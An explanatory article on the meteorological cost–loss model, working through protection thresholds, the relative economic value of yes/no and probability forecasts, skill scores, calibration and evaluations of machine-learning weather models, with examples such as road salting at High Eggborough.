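# The cost–loss model and the decision value of weak probability forecasts, from weather warnings to AI risk

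## When protection pays: the cost–loss model

The cost–loss model, developed in meteorology, shows when it makes sense to pay for protection against an event that may not happen. It does when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection would prevent. Meteorologists use the model to advise people when to act on a forecast and to work out what a forecast is worth. The same arithmetic applies to any hazard for which someone can state a probability, a cost and a loss.

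A highway engineer deciding whether to salt a road on a winter evening faces the cost–loss problem in its simplest form. Salting costs the same whether or not ice forms. If the engineer does not salt and ice forms, traffic slows, cars crash, and an injured driver may sue the local authority. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, give illustrative British figures of £20,000 to salt an authority's roads for one night and £160,000 in losses if ice forms on unsalted roads. The expense in each of the four possible cases can be written in terms of C, the cost of protecting, and L, the loss.

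| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Salt the road | C = £20,000 | C = £20,000 |
| Leave it unsalted | L = £160,000 | 0 |

C appears twice because the engineer pays for the salt before knowing the outcome, and because the simplest version of the model treats salting as complete protection. Let p be the probability of ice. The average expense of each choice is then:

Protect: C
Do not protect: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

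Protecting is cheaper on average when C < pL, which is to say when **p > C/L**.

The ratio C/L is called the cost–loss ratio, written α, and in this simple case it is also the probability above which protection pays. For the engineer it is £20,000/£160,000, or 0.125. On a night with a 20% chance of ice, leaving the road unsalted costs £32,000 on average, so the engineer should spend the £20,000 on salting. On a night with a 10% chance, the average loss is only £16,000, so the engineer should not salt. Salting is the right decision on every 20% night, even though the salt will be wasted on about four out of five of them.

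The threshold α depends on the user's costs and losses, so two people given the same forecast p can rightly do opposite things. A forecaster who does not know a user's costs and losses cannot choose the threshold for that user. If C is larger than L, no probability is high enough to justify protection, because protecting costs more than the damage even when the event is certain.

### Deciding without a forecast

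Suppose the engineer has no forecast, only a record of past winters. The record gives the base rate o, which is how often the event happens over many occasions (meteorologists call it the climatological frequency). Since o is the same every night, comparing it with α gives the same result every night, so the engineer should either always salt or never salt.

Always salting costs C per night. Never salting costs L on the fraction o of nights when ice forms, an average of oL per night. A user without a forecast picks the option with the lower average cost, C or oL. Salting on randomly chosen nights does not help, because the average cost then falls between C and oL.

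The other reference point is perfect foresight. An engineer who always knew whether ice would form would salt only on icy nights, at an average expense of oC.

Thornes and Stephenson calculated these expenses for High Eggborough, a site on the M62 motorway between Leeds and Hull. In the winter of 1995/96, the road surface there fell to 5°C or below on 77 nights, and to freezing or below on 33 of them, so the base rate was 33/77, or about 0.43.

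| Strategy | Average expense per night | Total over the 77 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Always protect | C | £1.54 million |
| Never protect | oL | £5.28 million |
| Perfect foresight | oC | £0.66 million |

With a base rate of 0.43 and a threshold of 0.125, an engineer without a forecast should salt every time. The gap between £1.54 million and £0.66 million, £0.88 million, is the most that any forecast could have saved. (The share of that gap which a real forecast closes is its relative economic value.)

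The base rate depends on which occasions one counts. Thornes and Stephenson left out the warmer nights because nobody would have thought of salting on them. Frost occurred on about 22% of all 151 nights from November to March. The advice does not change here, since 0.22 is still above 0.125, but a user with α = 0.3 would be advised to "always protect" based on the 77 colder nights and "never protect" based on all 151. The 77 nights were also selected using measured temperatures, which the engineer did not have in advance, so the £1.54 million is a slightly idealised benchmark.

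### When protection is only partial

Salt does not prevent every accident, and few protective measures remove the whole loss. Let e, the effectiveness, be the share of the expected loss that the measure removes. A user who protects now pays C and also bears the remaining loss when the event happens:

Protect: C + p(1 − e)L
Do not protect: pL

Protecting is cheaper when C < peL, so the threshold rises to **C/(eL)**.

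If salting prevented only half of the £160,000 loss, the engineer's threshold would double from 0.125 to 0.25, and salting would no longer be worthwhile on a night with a 20% chance of ice. If it prevented less than an eighth of the loss, the threshold would exceed 1, and salting would not be worthwhile even if ice were certain. Halving the effectiveness of salting raises the threshold as much as doubling its cost.

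*Predictability and economic value*, by David Richardson of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives a more general version in which all four expenses in the table can differ, so a false alarm may cost more or less than a justified one. The threshold is the amount protection wastes when the event does not occur, divided by the sum of that waste and the net amount protection saves when the event does occur. With complete protection, the waste is C and the net saving is L − C, so the threshold is again C/L. In every version, the threshold is the cost of protecting divided by the loss that protection can prevent.

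The preventable part of a loss can be well below the total. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, a report for NASA, surveyed American farms and businesses and put their annual weather losses at $12.7 billion. With adequate warning, people could have averted only $5.3 billion of this, about 42%. Many respondents gave estimates rather than figures from their accounts, so the share is rough. At that share, someone who divided the cost of a measure by the total loss instead of the preventable loss would set the threshold at less than half its proper level and protect too often.

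Preventable loss is also hard to observe, but it can be inferred from how firms respond to warnings. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas–Fort Worth about tornado warnings, asking what it cost them to respond and how they would react at stated probabilities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The average cost of responding, weighted to match the national mix of firm sizes, was about $12,900. Dividing that cost by the probability at which a firm begins to act gives the preventable loss that would justify its behaviour, about $51,700 for a firm that acts at 25% and $12,900 for one that waits for certainty. The method assumes that firms already follow the cost–loss rule, so it would underestimate the preventable loss of a firm that waits too long out of habit.

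### Cost–loss ratios in practice

Few researchers have measured cost–loss ratios for real decisions. Richardson collects four published examples.

| Decision | Cost–loss ratio | Probability at which protection starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting raisins while they dry | 0.03 | about 1 in 33 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 | 1 in 50 to 1 in 20 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 | 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8 |
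| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 1 in 8 |

All of them are low, and Richardson thinks low ratios are generally more common than high ones. This is mostly because protection tends to take some labour, some fuel or a load of salt, while the thing at risk is a season's crop or a motorway full of cars. Roulston and Smith illustrate this with Aesop's fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. The villagers' cost is the work they miss by running up the hill, which Roulston and Smith put at an hour for six people. Their loss is part of the flock, one of the most valuable things the village owns. The boy should therefore call for help even when a wolf is fairly unlikely.

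Selection probably contributes too. A measure with a cost–loss ratio of 0.8 saves at most a fifth of the loss, even when the event is certain, so people have little reason to buy the equipment or learn the routine. Studies of people who protect themselves will therefore mostly cover cheap measures.

These are only four examples, and the road figure is an estimate. Thornes and Stephenson calculated the £160,000 in damage on icy nights by multiplying an assumed nightly cost of £20,000 by a benefit–cost ratio of 8 to 1 for winter road maintenance. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, calls a ratio of 1/10 typical for users of weather warnings, but he cites the 2001 paper for this figure, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the examples support the conclusion that thresholds of a few percent are common in commercial life, and that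 farmers and airlines can have good reason to act on events that will probably not happen.

### Origins and assumptions

Richardson traces the model to a 1922 paper on the effectiveness of weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. Howard and colleagues credit the threshold rule to a 1952 paper by the American meteorologist J. C. Thompson, who later wrote the NASA report. Thompson and Glenn Brier set out the rule again in a 1955 paper. Glahn (2004) considers the 1952 and 1955 papers landmarks of the field.

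Allan Murphy of Oregon State University then did much to turn the rule into a way of valuing forecasts. In 1976 he extended the rule to losses that protection only partly prevents, and in 1977 he compared the value of base rates, yes-or-no forecasts and probability forecasts for the same users. Palmer and Richardson (2014) open *Decisions, decisions…!* with his view that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only through the decisions they influence.

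The algebra behind the rule assumes two actions and two outcomes. Real users often have more choices, such as salting only the bridges or waiting for a later forecast. Thompson considered several kinds of decision in his 1972 report. He found that the differences could be large for an individual user but were generally small for the economy as a whole, so he kept to the simple choice.

The user must also be able to express every consequence on one numerical scale, though it need not be money. Palmer and Richardson give the example of a regional governor who may order a city to evacuate before a hurricane, where C is the cost of the evacuation and L includes human suffering. They say L still needs a number, at least in principle. Someone who refuses to weigh suffering against the cost of an evacuation cannot compute a threshold, although whatever probability they act on will imply one.

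The model also assumes that the user faces the same kind of decision many times and cares only about the average expense. Over many winters, the engineer's average bill will roughly match the calculated average, but on a single night the bill is £20,000, £160,000 or nothing. Thompson noted that a user with limited capital might not survive a run of losses that would even out in the long term, and would want to guard against it. A risk-averse user should therefore start protecting at a probability below C/L. Richardson shows that the rule keeps the same form if the user replaces money with utilities, numbers that express how good or bad each outcome is for that person.

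Calculations for a series of decisions usually assume a constant base rate and independent events. Stephenson thinks a constant base rate is a good approximation within a season or so, but he doubts that events are independent, since one day of extreme heat often follows another.

Finally, p has to be right. Thornes and Stephenson list precise knowledge of the probability of bad weather among the conditions for using the ratio. If the engineer reads 20% on nights when the true frequency is 5%, and C/L lies between the two, following the rule wastes salt.

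### A low probability and a useful forecast

The claim that a low probability can justify protection is easy to confuse with the claim that a forecast improves the decision. The model supports both, but they need different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

Whether a low probability justifies protection depends on the probability, the cost of protection and the loss it would prevent. The probability can come from any source, including the base rate. Suppose rain falls on 5% of the days when a grower has raisins drying, and a forecaster announces a 5% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts match the observed frequency perfectly. If protecting the crop costs 3% of the loss it would prevent, a 5% chance of rain justifies protecting it every day. But the forecaster has contributed nothing, because the grower's own records lead to the same decision.

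A forecast improves a decision only if it changes what the user does and the changes save money on balance. Richardson uses this test of value in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article on ECMWF's ensemble prediction system. Applying the test requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, which can be used to compare what the user would have paid with and without the forecasts.

How a forecast can help depends on what the user would do without it. In Stephenson's worked example, a hazard has a base rate of 1 in 30 and the user's cost–loss ratio is 1/10. Protecting every day costs three times as much on average as never protecting, so this user does nothing by default. A forecast can help only by identifying days when the risk is above 10%. The engineer at High Eggborough salts by default, and needs a forecast that identifies nights when it is safe not to.

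The Met Office forecasts for that winter did this, though not by much. They predicted frost on 35 of the 77 nights and no frost on the other 42. Frost came on 4 of those 42 nights, or just under 10%, which is below the engineer's threshold of 12.5%, so it was cheaper to leave the roads unsalted on those nights. Doing so saved £760,000 in salt on the 38 nights that stayed above freezing and cost an extra £560,000 on the 4 that did not, for a net saving of £200,000. If frost had come on two more of the 42 nights, the forecasts' accuracy would have fallen only from 87% to 84%, but following them would have cost the authority £120,000 more than salting every night.

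## How a forecast with little skill can have value

The frost forecasts at High Eggborough saved the road authority £200,000 of the £880,000 that perfect forecasts would have saved, so their relative economic value, written V, was 0.23. V is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast that does no better than the user's best fixed policy, which is either always protecting or never protecting. V is negative when following the forecast costs more than that policy, and it has no lower limit.

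V depends on both the forecast and the user. The same frost forecasts would have had a V of 0.74 for a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.43, but well below zero for a user with a ratio of 0.05, who should have ignored them. A forecast with little skill, meaning that it is only slightly more accurate than a simple reference such as the base rate, can therefore still be quite valuable to certain users. Identifying those users requires describing the forecast's errors separately from the user's costs.

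### Hits, misses and false alarms

A yes/no forecast can turn out in four ways. These are the counts for the 77 nights at High Eggborough.

| | Frost | No frost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost forecast | 29 (hits) | 6 (false alarms) | 35 |
| No frost forecast | 4 (misses) | 38 (correct all-clears) | 42 |
| Total | 33 | 44 | 77 |

The hit rate H is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, here 29 of the 33 frosts, or 0.88. The false alarm rate F is the share of non-events for which the forecaster gave an alarm, here 6 of the 44 frost-free nights, or 0.14. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that were false, here 6 of 35, or 0.17.

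The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which an alarm is raised, and the false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false. The two are close at High Eggborough, but they can differ widely when the event is rare. Non-events then vastly outnumber events, so a forecaster who raises an alarm on only a tenth of non-events can still produce many more false alarms than hits.

H means little without F, because someone who predicts frost every night has a hit rate of 1 but also a false alarm rate of 1. If H and F are equal, an alarm is as likely before a frost-free night as before a frosty one, so it carries no information. In *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018) use the term "discrimination" for the ability to tell the two kinds of occasion apart, and they treat it as the property that matters most for decisions.

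### The formula for V

Suppose a user protects when the forecast is "yes" and does nothing when it is "no". With a base rate of o, the four outcomes have these frequencies and expenses.

| Outcome | How often | Expense |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Ho | C |
| False alarm | F(1 − o) | C |
| Miss | (1 − H)o | L |
| Correct all-clear | (1 − F)(1 − o) | 0 |

The average expense of following the forecast is therefore:

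E(forecast) = C[Ho + F(1 − o)] + L(1 − H)o

The best fixed policy costs C or oL, whichever is smaller, and perfect foresight costs oC. V compares the three:

V = [E(fixed policy) − E(forecast)] / [E(fixed policy) − E(perfect)]

Dividing every expense by L removes the monetary units, so the result depends only on α, o, H and F. It takes two forms because users protect by default only when α is low.

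If α < o (the user protects by default):
**V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [o/(1 − o)] × [(1 − α)/α]**

If α ≥ o (the user does nothing by default):
**V = H − F × [(1 − o)/o] × [α/(1 − α)]**

A user who protects by default gains from correct all-clears, which save the cost of protecting, and loses from misses. A user who does nothing by default gains from hits and loses from false alarms. The engineer at High Eggborough protects by default, and the formula for such users gives 0.864 − 0.121 × 0.75 × 7, or 0.23, which matches the figure from the accounts.

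The formula also holds when protection is partial, provided L is replaced with the preventable loss. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) show in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* that the unpreventable part of the loss appears in all three expenses and cancels out.

V is greatest for the user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. As α rises towards o, the penalty for misses shrinks and V rises. Once α passes o, the penalty for false alarms grows and V falls. At α = o the terms in square brackets cancel in both forms, which leaves:

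**Maximum V = H − F**

This makes sense because a user with α = o pays the same on average whether they always protect or never protect, so any information is useful. For other users, one of the two policies already works reasonably well, and a forecast has to beat it.

H − F was already in use as a skill score, under the names of Peirce, Kuipers, and Hanssen and Kuipers. Richardson points out that it is also the largest value a yes/no forecast can have for anyone. It follows that a forecast has some value to some user whenever H exceeds F, however small the gap. (If F exceeds H, the user can do the opposite of what the forecaster advises.)

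### Which users gain

A forecast can help only if the user does something different after a "yes" than after a "no". Protecting after a "yes" is worthwhile only if the event follows "yes" forecasts with a frequency above α. Leaving things unprotected after a "no" is worthwhile only if the event follows "no" forecasts with a frequency below α. A yes/no forecast therefore helps exactly those users for whom:

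**frequency after "no" < α < frequency after "yes"**

Protection pays even after a "no" for users whose cost–loss ratio is below this range, and does not pay even after a "yes" for users above it. The best action for these users is the same every time, so they lose money by following the forecast.

At High Eggborough the two frequencies were 0.095 and 0.83, and the engineer's ratio of 0.125 was just inside the lower end of that range. This is why the engineer got only 0.23 of the possible saving from forecasts that were right 87% of the time. Richardson notes that the width of the range is related to another skill measure, the Clayton skill score, which is the difference between the two frequencies.

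Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in a form that is often easier to use. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Before any forecast, the odds of the event are o/(1 − o). A "yes" multiplies them by H/F, and a "no" multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F):

Odds after "yes" = [o/(1 − o)] × H/F
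Odds after "no" = [o/(1 − o)] × (1 − H)/(1 − F)

The user's threshold odds are α/(1 − α). A "yes" forecast justifies protection if the odds of the event after it are above this threshold, and a "no" forecast justifies doing nothing if the odds after it are below the threshold. Setting V to zero in the two formulas gives the same conditions.

The ratio H/F, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, measures how strong an alarm is as evidence. An alarm justifies acting if H/F is at least the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. If a user's threshold odds are ten times the prior odds, alarms must be at least ten times as likely before an event as before a non-event.

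### A forecast whose alarms are mostly false

Consider a hazard that strikes on 2% of occasions, and a forecaster who catches half of the events (H = 0.5) while raising an alarm on a tenth of the non-events (F = 0.1). Over 1,000 occasions, the counts would be:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| No alarm | 10 | 882 | 892 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

By most everyday standards, this is a poor forecaster. About 91% of the alarms are false, and the forecaster misses half of the events. The forecaster is right 89% of the time, whereas someone who never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time.

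But the alarms do carry information. The event follows 10 of the 108 alarms (9.3%) and 10 of the 892 all-clears (1.1%). An alarm raises the odds of the event fivefold, from 1:49 to 5:49. Any user whose cost–loss ratio α is between about 0.011 and 0.093 can save money by following the forecasts.

The table shows the total expense over 1,000 occasions for four users. Each loses £100,000 whenever the event occurs and they are unprotected, and they differ only in the cost of protection.

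| α | Cost of protecting | Best fixed policy | Following the forecast | Perfect forecast | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | £500 | Always protect: £500,000 | £1,054,000 | £10,000 | −1.13 |
| 0.02 | £2,000 | Either: £2,000,000 | £1,216,000 | £40,000 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | £5,000 | Never protect: £2,000,000 | £1,540,000 | £100,000 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | £20,000 | Never protect: £2,000,000 | £3,160,000 | £400,000 | −0.73 |

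The user with α = 0.05 pays for 98 useless protective measures, at a total of £490,000, and still comes out £460,000 ahead, because the 10 hits prevent £1 million in losses for only £50,000. (This assumes that the user keeps responding after a long run of false alarms, which people do not always do.)

The negative figures apply to users who follow the forecast even though it does not suit them. They can always avoid the loss by returning to their fixed policy.

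With much less skill, the range becomes very narrow. If H were 0.11 and F were 0.10, the event would follow 2.2% of alarms and just under 2.0% of all-clears. Only users whose α lies between those two figures would gain, and the best-placed of them would get only 1% of the possible saving. These users were almost indifferent to begin with, since a forecast that shifts the odds by a tenth can change only decisions that were already that close.

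### Why high stakes do not make a forecast valuable

The larger the potential loss is compared with the cost of protection, the lower the probability at which protection is worthwhile. This threshold can be so low that protection is worthwhile whatever the forecast probability, so high stakes alone do not make a poor forecast useful.

The user with α = 0.005 is in the same position as the raisin grower. The base rate is four times the threshold, so this user should always protect, whether or not there is an alarm. Protecting only after alarms would more than double the total expense, because the ten missed events would cost £1 million.

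The effect of raising the stakes is easiest to see by holding the cost of protection at £2,000 and letting the loss grow.

| Loss | α | V |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| £100,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| £200,000 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| £400,000 | 0.005 | −1.13 |

As the loss grows, the forecast at first becomes more valuable because the user's threshold falls towards the base rate. Once the threshold drops below the base rate, protecting every time becomes more and more worthwhile, so the forecast adds less, and soon following it is worse than always protecting.

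A user with a very low α can still benefit from a forecast, but only if a "no" is reliable enough to justify not protecting. For the user with α = 0.005, the event would have to follow fewer than 1 in 200 "no" forecasts. With F still at 0.1, the forecaster would need to catch at least 78% of events instead of 50%. The user with α = 0.2 needs alarms that multiply the odds of the event by more than 12, so a forecaster who catches half the events could raise alarms on no more than about 4% of the non-events. Improving the forecast for one of these users would not necessarily improve it for the other.

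### Why probability forecasts help more users

A forecaster who gives only a "yes" or a "no" has chosen one threshold for everyone. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains that such a forecast amounts to two probabilities, the frequency of the event after a "yes" and after a "no". In the example above these are 9.3% and 1.1%, so the forecast is of no use to anyone whose threshold for acting is above 9.3% or below 1.1%.

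Suppose that the same forecaster, with no new information about the hazard, now separates strong alarms from weak ones. Of the 108 alarms, 20 are strong, and the event follows 6 of them (30%). The other 88 are weak, and the event follows 4 of them (4.5%). The user with α = 0.2, who lost heavily by responding to every alarm, can now respond only to the strong ones. That costs £400,000 in protection and £1.4 million in losses, a total of £1.8 million, against £2 million for never protecting. V rises from −0.73 to about 0.13, and users with α between 0.011 and 0.30 can now gain from the forecast.

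Weather services usually produce probabilities with an ensemble, a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of 50 runs produce heavy rain, the raw probability is 20%. Each user then picks a threshold and protects whenever the probability exceeds it, which turns the probabilities into a yes/no forecast tailored to that user. A lower threshold catches more events but produces more false alarms, which suits users with a low α. If events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, the best threshold is the user's α.

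Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast using ECMWF predictions, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The single yes/no forecast gave users with an α of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but users with an α below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. The ensemble was better for every user and benefited a much wider range of them, provided that each chose a suitable threshold. Using a single threshold for everyone would have lost much of this benefit.

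An ensemble can also be more valuable than a single, more detailed forecast that needs comparable computing power. Zhu and colleagues compared the two at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction in spring 1999, using a 14-member ensemble and a single forecast at twice the resolution. They looked at the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard guide to large-scale weather, and defined events with a base rate of 10%. One day ahead, the single forecast was better for users with an α between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the ensemble was better for most others. From three to five days ahead, the ensemble was better for nearly all users.

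The 14-member ensemble did poorly for users with a very low α because the smallest warning it can give is one member in 14, so it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000. Richardson found in an idealised study that going from 10 members to 50 helped users generally, but that further increases mainly helped those with a low α. Ensembles of several hundred members offered potential gains when the event had a base rate of 1% and users were concentrated at low values of α.

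Many published value curves also somewhat overstate a forecast's value, because researchers often choose each user's best threshold using the same data they use to calculate V. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calls the result potential value and warns that actual value can be lower if conditions change or the sample is too small to estimate the best threshold well. Zhu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adjusting their ensemble probabilities on data from February and testing them on data from April to June.

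### What skill scores say about value

Weather services mostly report skill scores, which sum up a forecast in one number without reference to any particular user. Two of the most common scores can differ widely for the same forecasts. Richardson gives the example of ECMWF ensemble forecasts, five days ahead, of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of 0.02. The forecasts seemed barely better than the base rate by their Brier skill score of 0.06, but good by their ROC skill score of 0.65. The highest V for any user was about 0.6.

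The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with someone who states the base rate every time:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base rate's Brier score)

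This score is the share of the possible savings that a population of users would together collect if their cost–loss ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and they all had the same amount at stake. Richardson traces this interpretation to a 1966 paper by Murphy.

The proof is short. Let every user have a potential loss of 1, so that protecting costs α, and let the forecaster state a probability p. Users with an α below p protect, and their costs add up to p²/2. If the event does not happen, that is the whole bill. If it does happen, the unprotected users, a share 1 − p of the total, lose 1 each. The bill is then p²/2 + (1 − p), which is equal to ½(1 − p)² + ½. Writing x for the outcome (1 or 0), a single formula covers both cases:

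Total bill = ½(p − x)² + ½x

The second term is what the users would have paid with perfect forecasts, and the first is the excess, which is always half the Brier score for that occasion. If the forecaster always states the base rate, each user follows their best fixed policy. The Brier skill score relative to the base rate is therefore the forecaster's savings over those fixed policies, as a share of the savings possible with perfect forecasts.

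The score of 0.06 is an accurate summary if users' cost–loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nine users in ten would then have a ratio above 0.1. For an event with a base rate of 0.02, these users would account for about 83% of the money that perfect forecasts could save, and most of them would need a very confident alarm before acting. The forecasts of heavy rain could rarely give one five days ahead. But real users of warnings seem to have much lower ratios, as the examples of raisins, orchards and aircraft fuel suggest.

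The ROC skill score measures discrimination. The relative operating characteristic, or ROC, is a graph of the hit rate against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold that a user might choose. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for forecasts that cannot tell events from non-events. The skill score rescales the area to run from 0 to 1:

ROC skill score = 2 × area − 1

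A yes/no forecast gives a single point on the ROC diagram, joined by straight lines to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under these lines is (1 + H − F)/2, so the ROC skill score is H − F, which is exactly the maximum value of V. For probability forecasts, the skill score is always somewhat higher than the maximum V. It therefore shows roughly how much the forecasts are worth to the user best placed to benefit from them, assuming any bias in the probabilities has been corrected.

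The forecaster with the 2% hazard has a ROC skill score of 0.40. But the Brier skill score is only 0.03 if users read an alarm as a 9.3% chance of the hazard and an all-clear as a 1.1% chance.

Forecasts can have skill by the ROC skill score even when they have none by the Brier skill score. Richardson shows this with ECMWF forecasts of unusually high 500-hectopascal heights from spring 2002. Their ROC skill score stayed above 0.4 for all ten days of the forecast, while their Brier skill score fell to zero after day 8.

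Richardson suggests treating the Brier and ROC skill scores as lower and upper bounds on the value of the forecasts, because low cost–loss ratios are probably more common than high ones. This is reasonable for a large and varied group of users, but an individual's V can be far below both scores. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* extends the economic interpretation to ECMWF's headline measure, the continuous ranked probability skill score, which averages the Brier skill score over all possible thresholds for what counts as an event. It therefore summarises the value of the forecasts, across many kinds of weather, to users whose cost–loss ratios are evenly spread.

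### Value in the evaluation of machine-learning forecasts

Developers of machine-learning weather models now report V alongside the usual skill scores. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare Google DeepMind's ensemble model with ECMWF's on the weather of 2019. For a user with α = 0.05 preparing for extreme heat, GenCast's V was 1.9 times ECMWF's. For a user with α = 0.01 preparing for a tropical cyclone, GenCast's V was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher three days ahead and 106% higher five days ahead.

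In the heat example, Price and colleagues defined extreme heat as a temperature above the 99.99th percentile, so its base rate is about 1 in 10,000. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the threshold odds are 1 to 19, so an alarm must multiply the odds by more than 500 before this user should respond. A forecast like the one in the 2% example, whose alarms multiply the odds by 5, would be useless to this user. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) use a similar evaluation for FGN, GenCast's faster successor, in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*.

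*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clean comparison of yes/no and probability forecasts, because both come from versions of the same system. The researchers turned Aardvark, a machine-learning model that issues a single forecast directly from raw observations, into an ensemble. They tested both versions on temperatures, winds and pressures in the highest or lowest tenth of the local record. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with an α between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble had value for users with an α between 0.01 and 0.89.

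The ensemble's advantage was also larger in value than in accuracy. Ten days ahead, the ensemble average had errors about 14% smaller than the single forecast's, but the ensemble's maximum V was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the single forecast. At about 30 Pacific weather stations, the ensemble average was less accurate than the single forecast for temperature two to four days ahead, yet the ensemble was still more valuable to users.

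*MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's model for predicting intense rain up to six hours ahead kept positive value for a broad range of users at four and six hours, when the value of rival methods was close to zero. The test cases were chosen for severe weather, though, so heavy rain was more common in them than on ordinary days. Since V depends on the base rate, these figures do not carry over directly to a user who consults the forecast every day.

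V also covers only choices between two actions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested a machine-learning ensemble and the ECMWF ensemble on a wider set of simulated decisions, including how much power a wind farm should promise to deliver. Better forecast skill did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change between tasks that looked alike. They also checked whether a user's actual expense matched the expense the forecast implied, which V does not measure. They found no published cost functions for real weather decisions and had to invent plausible ones, so their results are better evidence that rankings can change than of which model a particular farmer or grid operator should use.

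Users with very low cost–loss ratios are still hard to help. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that, for extremes of rain, wind speed and 500-hectopascal height, the models tested provided little or no value at ratios below 0.01. If the event's base rate is above 1%, a user with a ratio that low protects by default, and can gain only from an all-clear that is wrong less than 1% of the time.

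## Calibration: when a stated probability can be taken at face value

The rule of protecting when p exceeds α can mislead a user if the stated probability is wrong. An engineer with a cost–loss ratio of 0.15, for example, will waste salt if the forecaster says 20% on nights when frost comes only 10% of the time. Users can act directly on a forecaster's numbers only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning that frost follows forecasts of 20% about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses. In symbols, if f is the stated probability and π is how often the event follows it, calibration requires π = f.

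Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, so it cannot be judged from a single forecast. If a forecaster is calibrated, frost follows a 20% forecast one time in five, so one frosty night after such a forecast is consistent with either perfect or poor calibration.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell users nothing new, like the one who gave the raisin grower a 5% chance of rain every morning. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) uses such a forecaster, who always states the base rate, to show that calibration and informativeness are different. This forecaster lacks resolution, which is how far the observed frequency of the event after each forecast differs from the base rate.

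Consider two forecasters over the same 1,000 nights, with frost on 200 of them. One says 20% every night. The other says 10%, 20% or 70%, with these results:

| Stated probability f | Nights | Frosts | Observed frequency π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 50% |

The base-rate forecaster is calibrated but has no resolution. The other forecaster's probabilities are biased and never correct, but frost is ten times as common after its 70% forecasts as after its 10% forecasts.

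In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to separate these two qualities within the Brier score:

**Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

Reliability = average of (f − π)²
Resolution = average of (π − o)²
Uncertainty = o(1 − o)

The averages are taken over all occasions. The reliability term has a confusing name, because a perfectly reliable forecaster scores 0 and higher scores are worse. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for all forecasters of an event. For the biased forecaster, the reliability term is 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.20² = 0.016.

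| | Base-rate forecaster | Biased forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.016 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.039 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.137 |

The biased forecaster has the better (lower) score because the gain from resolution is larger than the penalty for bias.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to read the terms, based on replacing each forecast probability with the frequency that followed it. For the biased forecaster, 10% becomes 5%, 20% becomes 10% and 70% becomes 50%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.121. The reliability term is this reduction (0.137 − 0.121). The resolution term is the difference between the corrected score and the score from always forecasting the base rate (0.160 − 0.121).

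### Why the threshold rule needs calibration

Suppose that when a forecaster states probability f, the event happens with frequency π. Protecting is then cheaper on average when π > α. If the forecaster is calibrated, π equals f, so every user can choose correctly by comparing f with α, and no other rule based on the forecasts alone costs less. If the forecaster is not calibrated, some stated f differs from its π, and any user whose α lies between the two will make the wrong choice by following this threshold rule.

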